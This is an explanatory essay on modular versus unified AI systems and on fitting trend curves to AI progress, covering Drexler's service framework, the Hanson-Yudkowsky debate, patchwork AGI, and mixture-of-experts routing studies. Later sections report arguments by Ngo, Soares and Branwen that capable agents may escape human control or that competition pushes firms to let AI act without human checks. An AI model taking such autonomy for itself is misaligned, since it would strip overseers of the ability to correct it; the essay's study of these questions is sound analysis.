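# Modular or unified AI, and how well idealised trend models fit the data

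## What "modular" and "unified" mean, and what a trend model is

Forecasters disagree about whether advanced AI will be modular or unified. A modular system is a collection of specialised parts that developers can train, use or replace separately. In a unified system, one jointly trained model performs most of the work on most tasks. Forecasters also disagree about how well a simple mathematical curve can describe the pace of AI progress. The two disputes are related because most such curves track a single rising number, which describes AI well only if its various abilities rise together.

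Much of the evidence on both topics comes from language models. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next token, a short chunk of text that is often a word or part of one. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, of which large models have billions. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic that training takes. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models.

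The AI market of early 2026 looked unified at the product level. *The Future of AI Is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) describes single, general-purpose models as the dominant product line, although it argues for a future of many. But a product sold as one system can be made of many parts, and several products can share a single underlying system. A description of AI as "modular" or "unified" therefore needs to specify the level it applies to, such as the product or its internal structure.

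### Three levels

At the lowest level, that of a single neural network, "module" has no settled meaning. Kvalsund and Lepperød (2025), in *The Generalist Brain Module*, found that some researchers mean a specialist confined to its own domain, while others mean a regular unit that repeats across the network. They define a module as a block of artificial neurons with sparse connections to its surroundings, and call a network monolithic when its computation is entangled in one structure. They focus on generalist modules, which use the same parameters in many positions, with each copy's role depending on its inputs. Ten copies of a million-parameter module require storing only a million numbers, compared with ten million for ten different modules of that size.

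The network is part of a larger system, which the user interacts with. The system may contain several models and a model router, which sends each request to one of them. It usually also has a harness, the software that manages a model's tools, memory and repeated calls. A self-driving car is an older example of a system with separate components for perception, planning and guidance.

The top level is an economy in which different firms run different AI services and buy from one another. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, mainly had this level in mind in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He described general AI as a growing set of bounded services, including the service of developing new services, and called this Comprehensive AI Services. He borrowed the software engineering practice of separating what a component does from how it works inside, which means starting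 from a desired behaviour and asking what could provide it.

As a result of that habit, an economy can be modular even when the network behind it is not. For example, a firm could sell translation, legal drafting and tutoring as three services at three prices, all running on the same model.

### Tests, and three awkward cases

Some practical questions help to sort systems at any level. Can a developer train one part without running the others? End-to-end training rules this out because it adjusts all the parts together against one final objective. Does a part do anything useful alone? Can an engineer replace it with a rival's version without retraining the rest? Could different firms own the parts? Do the parts work towards the same goal, and can each access what the others have stored?

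*Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), by a critic who had discussed the model with Drexler, observes that a general AI could be modular without humans specifying the role of each module.

The tests give the same result for easy cases but different results for harder ones. Three of the harder cases are a thousand copies of one model running at once, a mixture of experts (a network that sends each token through a few of its many small subnetworks), and one model that calls a calculator and a search engine.

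| | A thousand copies of one model | A mixture-of-experts network | One model with a calculator and a search engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate training | No | Usually no | Yes |
| Separate use | Yes | No | Yes |
| Separate replacement | Yes | Not without retraining | Yes |
| Separate ownership | In part: customers can rent copies | No | Yes |
| Shared goals | Same training, but instructions can differ | Yes | Only the model has anything like a goal |
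| Shared memory | Only if the harness provides it | Yes | The model and its harness hold it |

The copies are modular in operation, because an operator can give each a different job, or delete half of them without stopping the others. They are unified in origin, because they all came from one training run. The thousand copies are therefore separate workers with a single source of progress. They share the same flaws, and a better training run improves all of them at once.

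Mixture-of-experts networks have a misleading name, because they are modular only in the narrow sense that most of the network is inactive for any given token. The router, which picks the subnetworks, or experts, for each token, normally trains together with them, and an expert removed from the network produces no usable output. Whatever the experts specialise in, these networks fail nearly every test for separable parts.

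The model with tools, by contrast, is a unified system with modular accessories under the definition given at the start, in which one jointly trained model performs most of the task. It passes all the tests of separateness, and the search engine may well belong to another company. But removing the calculator makes the system worse at arithmetic, whereas removing the model leaves no system. The number of parts is therefore a poor guide to whether a system is modular. How the work is divided among them matters more, and that can change from one task to the next.

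### Where the dispute came from

The argument predates today's language models. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, debated it on the blog Overcoming Bias from June to December 2008, according to Hanson's later *Debating Yudkowsky*. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. They debated whether one AI could improve itself so quickly, and so largely on its own, that it would overtake everyone else. Yudkowsky thought it could, while Hanson expected improvement to spread across many parties who trade and copy.

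Part of that quarrel was about the replacement test, though neither man used the term. Yudkowsky argued that AIs with different designs would find it hard to trade what they had learned. Even if two AIs each formed a concept of an apple, their thoughts would still be "effectively written in a different language". Hanson answered that new technologies nearly always start with many incompatible styles and then converge on shared standards, after which improvements can accumulate across a whole community.

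Drexler's report moved the question from how AI improves to how AI divides up its tasks. His slides for a January 2019 workshop, Drexler (2019), *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, summarise the claim as "The 'C' in CAIS does the work of 'G' in AGI". (CAIS is his abbreviation for Comprehensive AI Services, and AGI is artificial general intelligence.) The slides also describe the framework as mostly descriptive and partly prescriptive. This matters when checking it against events, since a recommendation isn't shown to be wrong just because nobody followed it.

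In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, Hanson saw Drexler as an ally with a different argument. He wrote that he had doubted innovation would come in large lumps, whereas Drexler doubted that tasks would. He also offered an economy-level test, which economists call make-or-buy. A firm tends to make for itself whatever needs tight coordination with its core decisions, and to buy what it can specify in a contract. If AI tasks mostly need such coordination, large unified providers should win. Drexler's critics, whom Hanson quotes at length, expected roughly this outcome.

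### A trend model in miniature

An idealised trend model is a forecast built from a few variables and an assumed mathematical form. A toy example with invented numbers shows these parts.

Take the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Suppose that testers measure the best available model three times, six months apart, and get 1.25 hours, 2.5 hours and 5 hours. The horizon has doubled every six months. If it goes on doing so, then t months after the last reading it will be

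H(t) = 5 × 2^(t/6) hours.

A forecaster wants to know when AI will be able to do a month of skilled work, which she counts as 160 hours. That is 32 times the last reading of 5 hours, or five doublings. At six months per doubling, the answer is 30 months.

The three readings in this forecast are measured. The doubling time of six months is fitted: it is the value that makes the curve agree with the readings. The rest is judgement. The forecaster chose a curve with a constant doubling time, she chose 160 hours as the threshold, and she took success on test tasks to stand for success at work. (Some judgement hides in the measurements too, since somebody picked the tasks.)

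The parts of the forecast set by judgement can easily affect the date more than the part fitted to data. If the true doubling time is seven months instead of six, the date moves back by five months. If the forecaster decides that the threshold should have been a working year, about 2,000 hours, reaching it takes 8.6 doublings and the date moves back by 22 months, with no change in the data.

Such models can still be useful. When Yudkowsky complained that Hanson's economic models treated AIs as sealed boxes, much like humans but cheaper, Hanson replied that "we must neglect most everything, and make false assumptions, to have tractable models". He wanted to know which false assumption would mislead most in the case at hand. That is a fair standard, and to meet it the modeller has to show what happens when the assumptions change.

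### Three curves that start out alike

The shape of the curve is usually the assumption that matters most. Growth is exponential if its doubling time is constant and superexponential if its doubling time shrinks, as it might if AI speeds up AI research. Yudkowsky made a short version of this argument: if computing power per dollar doubles every eighteen months when humans do the research, what happens once computers do it? A logistic curve is S-shaped. It rises almost exponentially at first, then levels off because money or data runs short or because a benchmark has a maximum score.

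All three can closely match the same early readings. In the table below, each doubling on the superexponential curve takes 10% less time than the one before, and the logistic curve has a ceiling of 100 hours.

| Months from the last reading | −12 | −6 | 0 | +12 | +24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (hours) | 1.25 | 2.5 | 5 | 20 | 80 |
| Superexponential (hours) | 1.34 | 2.5 | 5 | 26 | 239 |
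| Logistic (hours) | 1.30 | 2.56 | 5 | 17 | 46 |

Over the year of measurement, the curves differ by at most 7%, which ordinary measurement error could hide, but two years later the highest forecast is five times the lowest. The logistic curve never reaches the 160-hour threshold, while the superexponential curve reaches it in about 22 months. Each doubling on the superexponential curve takes 10% less time than the one before (5.4 months, then 4.86, then 4.37), so infinitely many doublings fit into 54 months, at which point the formula gives an infinite horizon. Nothing real can follow the curve that far, so a forecaster who uses it also has to judge where it stops applying.

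A good match with past data is only weak evidence for a trend model. In-sample fit is agreement with the data that the modeller used to set the parameters. Some of that agreement is automatic, because a curve with three adjustable numbers can usually pass exactly through three readings, whatever they are. A modeller who tries a dozen shapes and keeps the closest will also get a good fit, even if all twelve are wrong.

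An out-of-sample test compares the curve with data that weren't used to fit it, so the curve can fail. In the example, a reading of 26 hours a year later would count against the logistic curve. A reading of 18 hours would count against the superexponential curve but not the other two, so even a proper test may not identify a single best curve while rival curves still predict similar values. Modellers can also run the test on old data, by fitting the early readings and predicting the later ones. This is a weaker test than publishing a forecast and waiting, because someone who already knows the later readings may have chosen a shape to suit them.

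### One number for many abilities

The toy model also treated AI ability as a single quantity. Whether that assumption is reasonable depends on whether AI systems are modular or unified, which is disputed.

Suppose AI ability consists of two services, one that writes software and one that runs laboratory equipment. Scores of 90 and 10 average 50, and so do scores of 50 and 50, but a job that needs at least 40 on both gets done only in the second case. If a single training run raises both scores together, as one would hope in a unified system, averaging them loses little information. If the services come from different firms and improve at different speeds, a steadily rising average can hide the one weak ability that prevents jobs from getting done.

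Modularity at the system level also complicates trend models. A benchmark score measures a model together with its harness, so a better harness can raise the score even if the model has not changed. A trend line through such scores combines progress in models with progress in harnesses, and the two may not continue at the same rate.

A single number can still be useful in a modular world. Economists use one figure to track the total output of a country's many separate firms, and Hanson's own 2008 forecasts relied on that tradition of modelling growth in whole systems. The figure works tolerably because firms trade and buyers can often replace scarce goods with plentiful ones. Similarly, one number for AI is safe if either the abilities behind it rise together or a strong ability can fill in for a weak one.

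## Theoretical arguments for modular and for unified systems

People argued about modular and unified AI for years before there were general-purpose systems to examine. They reasoned from watchmaking, the history of firms and the mathematics of learning, and most of their arguments are about which arrangement gets the same work done with less effort.

### Simon's watchmakers

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, told a story about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). Both make watches of 1,000 parts. Customers keep phoning them, and when either man puts down an unfinished assembly to answer, it falls apart. Tempus builds each watch in a single run. Hora makes stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a bigger one, and joins ten of the bigger ones into a watch. He has to complete 111 assemblies per watch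 (100 + 10 + 1) instead of one, but each takes only ten steps.

Suppose each step carries a 1% chance of interruption. Tempus finishes a watch only after 1,000 clear steps in a row, and his chance of that on any attempt is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. Hora needs ten clear steps, and gets them about 90% of the time. On average, it takes (1/0.99^n − 1)/0.01 steps to get n clear ones in a row. That comes to about 2.3 million steps per watch for Tempus and about 1,170 for Hora, who is therefore some 2,000 times faster. (Simon's own, rougher arithmetic gave 4,000.)

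Simon concluded that complex things that evolve, or that people build gradually, will mostly consist of stable parts made of smaller stable parts. He added that such systems tend to be nearly decomposable, meaning that components within a part affect one another strongly and quickly, while separate parts affect one another weakly and slowly. In his example, a building has well-insulated rooms divided into thinly partitioned cubicles. Temperatures even out within a room long before they even out between rooms. An engineer can therefore study one room by itself over a short period, and needs only each room's average temperature over a longer one.

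Hora's advantage depends heavily on the interruption rate. It shrinks to about 50% when the rate is 0.1% per step. At 0.01%, Tempus is faster, needing roughly 1,050 steps per watch to Hora's 1,110, because Hora still has to do all the extra joining. Modularity adds work, so it helps only where failures are common and each one undoes a lot of progress.

Simon's argument gives little reason to expect modules inside a neural network trained all at once. Training resembles Tempus's method in that all the parameters change together, but developers regularly save a copy of the parameters and restart from the latest copy after a hardware failure. This gives them Hora's protection against interruptions without dividing the network into parts. Unlike a half-built watch, a half-trained network also works, though less well than a fully trained one.

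It applies better to the work a finished system does. A model that makes a fatal error on 1% of steps will almost never complete a 1,000-step task unless something catches the errors. This is a good reason to split long tasks at points where the result can be checked, but not to use different models for the pieces, since one model could do all of them and the checking too.

### Services that develop services

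In the case for Comprehensive AI Services, Drexler argues that advances in AI will let people automate any human task bit by bit, including the tasks of AI research. Developing new services then becomes a service itself. A customer can order a service that nobody yet offers, so the collection of services can eventually do whatever a general agent could. Drexler concludes that there is little practical reason to build such an agent, which would be harder to make and more dangerous.

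Drexler also separates the development of a system from its use. A translation system doesn't need to include the machinery for building AI systems. Self-driving cars can send their driving data to a central developer, which learns from millions of miles a day, while the software in each car stays fixed long enough to be tested. In the older picture of AGI that Drexler was arguing against, a single agent learns, acts, and rewrites itself as it goes.

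Part of this argument is true by definition, since "comprehensive" stands in for "general". Drexler writes that anyone who expects an AGI agent to offer more has either misunderstood the model or thinks it unworkable. But the definition leaves open how many systems will supply the services, and one model might supply them all. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo complained that "service" was a fuzzy notion. He pointed out that if any useful computation counts, then each lobe of the human brain is a service, and the combination would still be unsafe in all the familiar ways.

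The argument therefore depends mainly on Drexler's claim that services are easier to build. He argues that they can grow out of ordinary engineering one step at a time, whereas a self-improving agent needs a conceptual breakthrough. The agent would also have to contain every function that the services perform and a way to coordinate them, so combining them in one system hides the complexity without reducing it. This is a good reply to anyone who treats generality as a single missing ingredient, but it is less persuasive against someone who expects one training process to produce many functions as by-products, because engineers would not then have to design them separately.

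Drexler expects very capable services to arrive before any general agent. He still thinks people will probably build AGI unless others actively prevent it, and he sees no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents.

### Firms, software and size

Hanson's make-or-buy test treats the question as one about the size of firms. In *How Lumpy AI Services?* he compared the fear of one dominant AI to Marx and Engels's prediction that capitalist firms would merge into a few giants. Being big saves firms some costs and adds others. Hanson wrote that smaller firms tend to be more efficient unless there is a special reason to be big, which is why most scholars today don't expect unregulated firms to become huge. If AI services face the same trade-off, they should have many suppliers.

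He then accused Drexler's critics of ignoring history. People have repeatedly underestimated how hard it is to run an enormous firm, and novice programmers underestimate how hard it is to write a large program without internal structure. In Hanson's view, the critics were repeating both mistakes because they imagined AI as shiny, unified and unlike all earlier technology.

The best answer to Hanson is that machine learning may have made modularity less useful in software. Peter McCluskey, whose review of Drexler's report Hanson quotes, agreed that modularity normally makes software easier to develop but thought it mattered less in machine learning. This is plausible because programmers divide code into modules largely so that people can read and repair it, and no one repairs a network by reading its parameters. Hanson replied that even the best learning systems of the time had considerable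 structure, and that systems with a much wider scope would need more. He also noted that particular kinds of system have become more or less integrated many times, but that these changes did not show a general trend.

Hanson's essay gives reasons not to test his view by counting AI companies. He lists several things that make technology firms larger than efficiency requires, including patent pools, the fixed costs of complying with regulation, and taxes on trade between firms but not on transfers inside them. These pressures could produce a market with three big AI providers even if modular systems were cheaper to build and run.

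### Patchwork AGI and the argument from cost

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) later adapted Drexler's idea to language-model agents in *Distributional AGI Safety*. They propose that general ability might first appear in a network of agents, none of which is general by itself, and call this patchwork AGI. In their example, four agents produce a financial report that none of them could produce alone. A coordinating agent asks a second agent to find company filings and market news, a third to extract the figures, and a fourth to analyse trends by running code. The coordinator then writes the summary.

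Their economic argument is that the most advanced model costs too much for the great majority of tasks, so businesses choose cheaper ones that are good enough. Even if the price of the best model falls a long way, a customised model may still be slightly cheaper. They therefore expect demand to support many specialised agents, and much of the progress to come from better ways of sending each task to the right one.

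Routing easy requests to a small model can save money, but routing errors can cancel the savings. Suppose a frontier model costs $1 per request, a small model costs 5 cents, and the small model is good enough for 90 requests out of 100. Sending everything to the frontier model costs $100, while a perfect router reduces the bill to $14.50. If the router also sends five of the ten hard requests to the small model, the bill falls to $9.75, but the firm gets five wrong answers. If each wrong answer does more than about $18 of damage, using the frontier model for everything would have been cheaper.

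The small model in this example could be a cut-down version of the same company's general model instead of a specialist, and the saving would be identical. So the argument from cost supports using models of several sizes more strongly than it supports dividing labour by subject. Tomašev and colleagues also identify the harness as a source of specialisation. Developers fill it with knowledge of a particular field, which can make an agent better in that field and worse elsewhere. Agents that run on one model can therefore differ, though they would still improve together, like the thousand copies described earlier.

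The network's density depends on how easy it is to connect agents. Tomašev and colleagues point to shared standards, such as the Model Context Protocol and the Agent2Agent protocol, which let agents find and use tools and other agents. The network will stay sparse if connecting agents remains difficult, but if it becomes nearly effortless, general ability could emerge quickly, perhaps because someone adds a better coordinator to existing agents. Tomašev and colleagues also allow for people in the network, as long as the people do only narrow jobs and the agents set the objectives.

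They list several advantages that groups of AI agents have over groups of humans. Agents can exchange information very fast, copies of one model may have fewer conflicts of interest, and a coordinator can deal with every agent directly, without layers of management. This counts against Hanson's comparison with firms, because slow communication, conflicting interests and layers of management are a large part of what stops human firms from growing. If AI removes them, a single provider could profitably keep far more work in-house than any human company does. The fixed cost of training also favours a single provider, because a training run costs the same however many industries the model serves.

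### A claimed proof against monolithic models

Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, went further and claimed to prove mathematically that single models incur a penalty that systems of specialised agents avoid. Their paper, for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reports no experiments.

They call the penalty the Average Trap. Imagine a model with one adjustable number, θ. Task A goes best at θ = 0 and task B at θ = 2, and the loss (a measure of error) on each is half the squared distance from the best value. Two specialists would each have a loss of zero. A single model that does both tasks equally often has to compromise at θ = 1, where it has a loss of ½ on each. If the loss on task B rose nine times as steeply, the compromise would move to θ = 1.8, and most of the damage would fall on task A. For any number of tasks, the penalty is approximately

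Σ (αₖ/2) (θ − θₖ)ᵀ Hₖ (θ − θₖ)

where αₖ is the share of task k in the mix, θₖ is the best parameter setting for that task, θ is the compromise, and Hₖ describes how steeply the loss rises as the parameters move away from θₖ.

The result depends on an assumption about capacity. If the model has a second adjustable number, it can use the first for task A and the second for task B, and the penalty disappears. The proof excludes this case by assuming that the loss on each task rises in every direction away from its best setting. That assumption fails with two numbers, because changing the second has no effect on task A. A line of settings is equally good for task A, another line is equally good for task B, and the model can use the setting where the lines cross. Large networks have many directions in which the settings can change without affecting a given task.

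Liao and colleagues acknowledge that real networks don't have such simple loss curves, but argue that their conclusion holds as long as the tasks pull the parameters in conflicting directions. However, neither task pulls on the parameters where the lines cross. Later in the paper, they also assume a model with enough capacity to fit all its training data perfectly, which would have zero training penalty. The Average Trap is a real problem for a small model with many tasks, but it should become less of a problem as models grow.

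Their more dramatic result is that specialists can need far less data than a single model. Let D be the number of dimensions needed to describe every possible input, and d the much smaller number needed for the inputs of one task. With N training examples, they estimate the error of a single model as N^(−1/D) and that of K specialists as K × N^(−1/d). For D = 20, d = 5 and K = 10, the single model needs 10^20 examples to reach an error of 0.1, while the specialists need 10^10.

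This comparison assumes low-dimensional data for the specialists but not for the single model. The single model's slow rate is a worst case in which the data fill all D dimensions, yet the paper itself assumes that real tasks occupy a few thin surfaces within that space. A very crude learner with no internal divisions could answer each new question by copying the answer to the most similar example it has stored. If the surfaces lie well apart, that example will come from the right surface. The learner's error then depends on d rather than D, just as it does for the specialists, so on these assumptions their ten-billion-fold advantage disappears.

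The paper's treatment of transfer, in which training on one task improves another, also favours specialists. The main analysis assumes that different tasks have no useful features in common. An appendix lets tasks share a fraction γ of their structure, which reduces the single model's penalty to (1 − γ) of its full size, so even complete sharing only brings the single model level with the specialists. But sharing should be able to put the single model ahead, because each specialist learns from N/K examples while the single model can learn the shared part from all N. If 100 tasks shared the whole of a ten-dimensional structure, the paper's own formula would give each specialist about 1.6 times the error of a model trained on everything.

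Liao and colleagues first assume a perfect router. When they drop that assumption, they estimate that the error rate of a neural-network router grows with the square root of K, the number of agents, so a hundred times as many agents means ten times as many misdirected requests for the same amount of router training. They argue that the total error first falls and then rises as agents are added, which would make some intermediate number of agents best. But the term they label as decreasing is proportional to K, so as written both terms increase and the best number of agents is one. The curve they describe would require each agent's task to become simpler as agents are added, which is plausible but not included in the formula.

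The paper also extends the argument from simple routing to networks in which agents pass work along, where each link can magnify or reduce the errors it receives. Ten links that each multiply an error by 1.2 make it about six times as large, while ten that each multiply it by 0.8 shrink it to about a tenth. Liao and colleagues attribute the frequent failures of multi-agent systems to badly chosen links, and recommend adding checks after long chains and before critical decisions. This advice is sound and close to the lesson of Simon's watchmakers, but it doesn't settle whether the agents should be different models.

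### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument on the other side comes from Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton reviewed the history of computer chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. In each field, researchers had built their own understanding of the problem into their programs. This helped for a while, but then progress stalled, and these programs were overtaken by more general methods, chiefly search and learning, that could use growing amounts of computing power. Sutton argued that because computing power keeps getting cheaper, researchers should stop building in their own ideas about how minds work.

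A division into modules is often an idea of this kind. When engineers split a self-driving car's software into perception and planning, they decide in advance what the perception part will pass to the planner, such as a list of objects with their positions and speeds. Anything missing from the list, such as where a pedestrian is looking, never reaches the planner. End-to-end training can also adjust the perception part in response to the planner's mistakes, so the system can learn to pass on whatever turns out to be useful. Sutton's objection was to hand-built knowledge, however, so it does not apply to a division that the system learns for itself.

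Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher whom Hanson quotes, used the same history to argue against Drexler. He concluded that end-to-end training beats a system of designed parts wherever it is feasible. He cited vision and language, and thought robotics was going the same way. Shah agreed with Drexler that services would come first, because structured approaches tend to be available sooner and to need less computing power. But once someone could build a single general agent, he expected it to outperform the services at most tasks.

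Drexler had anticipated this objection. He asked what it would mean to train one system end to end on conversation, driving and AI research, what its inputs would be, and what single objective would train it well on all three. Researchers at the time had trouble transferring skills even between similar video games. He also argued that training on one task leaves gaps. A system trained only on roads would rarely see a child run after a ball, which is common in playgrounds, so a driving system should draw on a separate, broader model of human behaviour.

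The objective of predicting the next token has since turned out to cover an enormous range of written tasks, which answers much of Drexler's question, but not the part about driving. His playground example shows the danger of narrow training data, but it also weakens his case, because one remedy is to train a single model on roads, playgrounds and everything else. Drexler has a stronger argument when he says that components can be distinct and still closely integrated, since a modular system could then pass on more than a list of objects. But closer integration also makes it harder to train or replace one component without the others.

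### Faculties that every service needs

Ngo offered a simpler economic argument for unity. Humans use most of the same mental faculties for most tasks. If AI services also need common faculties, such as understanding language or planning, building these once in a single system would be more efficient. It would be better still if that system could pick up new tasks as quickly as people do, without retraining, though Ngo thought it would then no longer be a service in Drexler's sense.

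The potential saving is large. Suppose the common faculties take 100 units of resources to build and each of 20 services needs another 5 units of its own. Twenty separate systems would take 2,100 units, and one combined system would take 200. But developers could also build the common faculties once, as a service that the other 20 use. This would take 200 units plus whatever is needed to connect them. Drexler recommends something similar, describing the reuse of focused abilities in many settings as a powerful form of transfer.

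The argument therefore depends on how well separate parts can share what they know. Ngo gives the example of writing his comments on Drexler, when he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas. That impression drew on conversations, essays and a lot of background knowledge, and it kept changing as he wrote. If one service held the impression and another wrote the essay, a summary passed between them would lose much of it, and frequent updates would turn them into something close to a single system. Many tasks don't have this problem; someone who needs a currency conversion, for example, can pass on two numbers without losing anything.

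### Strong services and weak services

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo condensed his objections into a dilemma for Drexler's plan, which needs services that are both safe and competitive. He argued that it is hard to ensure that powerful services are safe, and hard to combine weak ones into something that can compete with a unified agent.

Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a harsher version in July 2022. He argued that if a system is split into separate services, either the services will lack the core of intelligence and be irrelevant, or one of them will contain enough general intelligence to bring back the whole problem of controlling it. He presented this in an imaginary dialogue with Drexler and warned that he might be misrepresenting him. He also expected undivided systems to improve so quickly that they would end the world before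 humans with limited services could prevent it.

Soares assumes that intelligence has a core that a service either contains or lacks. If general ability is an accumulation of many skills, there may be no point at which a service suddenly has enough of it. Whether such a core exists is part of the dispute, so his version of the argument will mainly persuade people who already think of intelligence as a single thing. Ngo's version requires only a gradual trade-off between power and safety.

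Drexler argues that safety depends more on the limits of the task than on the intelligence applied to it. A translation system might have superhuman knowledge of psychology, history and engineering, but its job ends when it has translated the text. Training it harder for speed and quality should leave it with less capacity for anything else. Independent services can also test and criticise one another's work, which is difficult to arrange inside a single agent.

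Ngo thought this worked for translation but not for the service that coordinates the others. Such an overseer would need a broad understanding of the world, control over other services, and the freedom to pursue plans for as long as they take. He guessed that Drexler would divide the overseer into limited services too, and Shah said he would make that argument himself. This leaves open whether a divided overseer can compete with an undivided one. The router that Liao and colleagues describe raises a milder version of the same difficulty because it has to recognise every kind of task the system might receive.

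Ngo and Shah also disagreed about which precedent to trust. Ngo noted that humans are our only example of general intelligence, and that we are individuals who pursue open-ended goals. Shah preferred the precedent of earlier technologies, which developed through piecemeal research. Ngo replied that no earlier technology had been able to do every human task, so evolution was still the closer comparison. Neither precedent is strong. Evolution selected organisms for reproduction, and AI companies select systems that customers will pay for.

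### Agents against tools

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI and statistics, argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that competition will favour agent AIs, which act on their own, over tool AIs, which advise a human who then acts. He reasoned that humans are slow and expensive, so a firm that lets its AI act without them will beat one that doesn't. He also argued that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because choosing what to compute, which data to collect and which experiment to run next are all actions, and a system that learns to choose them well will learn faster.

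McCluskey illustrated the economic point with the search for a cancer cure. If humans have to divide the search into smaller goals and check each one, they might find the cure hours or months later than an agent would. He wasn't sure the delay would make people choose the agent, but he found the example unsettling. Ngo expected a similar pressure inside companies, where a chief executive who can't improve on the AI's strategic advice would have no reason to be there. Shah answered that a human check need not slow things down much if the AI does most of the thinking, and compared it to following a route from a map application while watching for closed roads. Ngo thought a person in that position was closer to a board of directors than to a chief executive.

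Branwen's argument is about autonomy, not unity. A thousand narrow agents that act without asking anyone would satisfy him and still be a modular system. Patchwork AGI has this form. But his point about learning does challenge Drexler's separation of development from use. If the best way to learn a job is to do it and choose what to try next, then the system that does the work and the system that improves it will tend to merge. Drexler could reply that a central developer can collect experience from all the copies and choose what to try next. Whether that is fast enough probably varies by industry.

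### What each side expects to see

Drexler, Shah and Ngo all expected useful specialised services to arrive before a general agent, so the early success of such services isn't evidence for one view over the others. They disagree more about what happens as computing power grows and systems take on a wider range of work.

| What to measure | Expected if the modular arguments are right | Expected if the unified arguments are right |
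|---|---|---|
| A specialist and a general model of equal cost, as computing power grows | The specialist keeps its lead or extends it | The lead shrinks and then reverses |
| Adding a new kind of task to a large model's training | Scores on the old tasks fall | Scores on the old tasks hold steady or rise |
| A team of different models and its best member, with equal budgets | The team regularly solves tasks that no member can | The best member does about as well alone |
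| Human-designed interfaces between parts | They survive as systems improve | End-to-end training replaces them |
| The source of sudden improvements | A better router or coordinator | A better training run |
| The market for AI services | Firms buy different functions from many suppliers | A few providers perform most functions themselves |
| The automation of AI research | Many separate tools take over one task after another | One general system takes over most of the work |

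The row on adding tasks is the most direct test of the Average Trap. Liao and colleagues expect the penalty to grow as the range of tasks widens, whereas the objection about capacity implies that it should shrink as models get larger. An experiment would have to vary both the range of tasks and the size of the model to distinguish the two effects.

For patchwork AGI, Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking the hardest tasks that the best groups of agents can complete, and how often new combinations of agents produce new abilities. They also suggest looking for stable clusters of agents that exchange unusually large amounts of information. A comparison between a group of agents and a single model must give both the same computing power, because five agents that together use five times as much may beat one agent simply by having more attempts.

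Shared goals and memories are harder to tabulate. *ChatGPT-4 is more unified than one would have expected*, an online comment looking back at Drexler's writing, notes that all copies of ChatGPT have the same memories and receive each upgrade together. It also suggests that people deny that a system is a monolith to draw attention to possible factions and power struggles inside it. On that view, a group of agents that never disagreed in any important way would count as unified, however many separate programs it contained.

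## Experiments on specialisation inside a single network

Mixture-of-experts networks are the obvious place to look for modules inside a single model, because their designers already divide them into parts. Researchers have studied whether these parts do different jobs and whether a developer could use some without the rest, but the answers depend heavily on how they define a job.

### How a mixture-of-experts layer works

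A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a hidden state, a list of numbers that represents the token and its context. In an ordinary (dense) model, each hidden state goes through one large block of artificial neurons. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces that block with many smaller ones, called experts, and an expert router that chooses among them.

The router multiplies the hidden state x by a table of learned numbers, which gives a score sᵢ for each expert. A formula called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

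pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

With four experts and scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, the weights are 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. The layer keeps only the top few. If it keeps two, the other two experts do no computing for this token, and the output is the weighted sum

y = 0.64 × E₁(x) + 0.24 × E₂(x)

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i. (Some models rescale the remaining weights so that they add up to 1.) The next layer has its own router and its own experts, so expert 5 in one layer has no special connection with expert 5 in the next. Some designs also include shared experts, which process every token.

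Without a correction, training tends to settle on a few experts and leave the others undertrained, as Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) explain in *RouterInterp*. Developers therefore add a load-balancing loss, a penalty for uneven use:

L = n × Σᵢ fᵢPᵢ

Here n is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average weight the router gives that expert. If the router uses four experts evenly and sends each token to one of them, every fᵢ and every Pᵢ is ¼, and L is 1. If it sends all tokens to the same expert with a weight close to 1, L is close to 4.

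Developers adopted this procedure to save computation, since a model can use as little as 2% of its parameters on a given token. The procedure does not assign experts to subjects such as law or chemistry, so any specialisation by subject would be a by-product.

### A standing committee

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, tested whether models use different experts for different subjects. They studied OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which have 64 routed experts per layer, and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 128. They drew questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, and grouped its 57 subjects into nine domains, such as mathematics, the humanities, and law and business. For each domain and layer, they listed the six or eight experts (depending on the model) with the highest average weight, then compared the lists.

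They measured overlap with Jaccard similarity, the number of items that two lists share divided by the number of different items across the two. Suppose mathematics and law each have a list of eight experts. If seven appear on both lists, there are nine different experts, and the similarity is 7/9, or 0.78. If four appear on both, it is 4/12, or 0.33. Two random lists of eight from 64 experts would share one on average, for a score of about 0.07.

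All three models scored about 0.87 overall, so two domains typically shared seven or eight of their top eight experts. The lowest score for any comparison was 0.53, in Qwen3. Wang, Xu and colleagues then looked for experts that ranked near the top in more than 80% of domains and varied little in rank. In the layers they highlight, two to five experts met these criteria and together received 30% to 70% of the total routing weight. They call this group the standing committee.

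They describe the committee as a core that handles grammar and the framing of a problem, and the other experts as a periphery that supplies specialist knowledge. The network sent words such as "which", "suppose" and "the" to committee members whatever the subject, but spread chemical symbols and financial jargon across many other experts.

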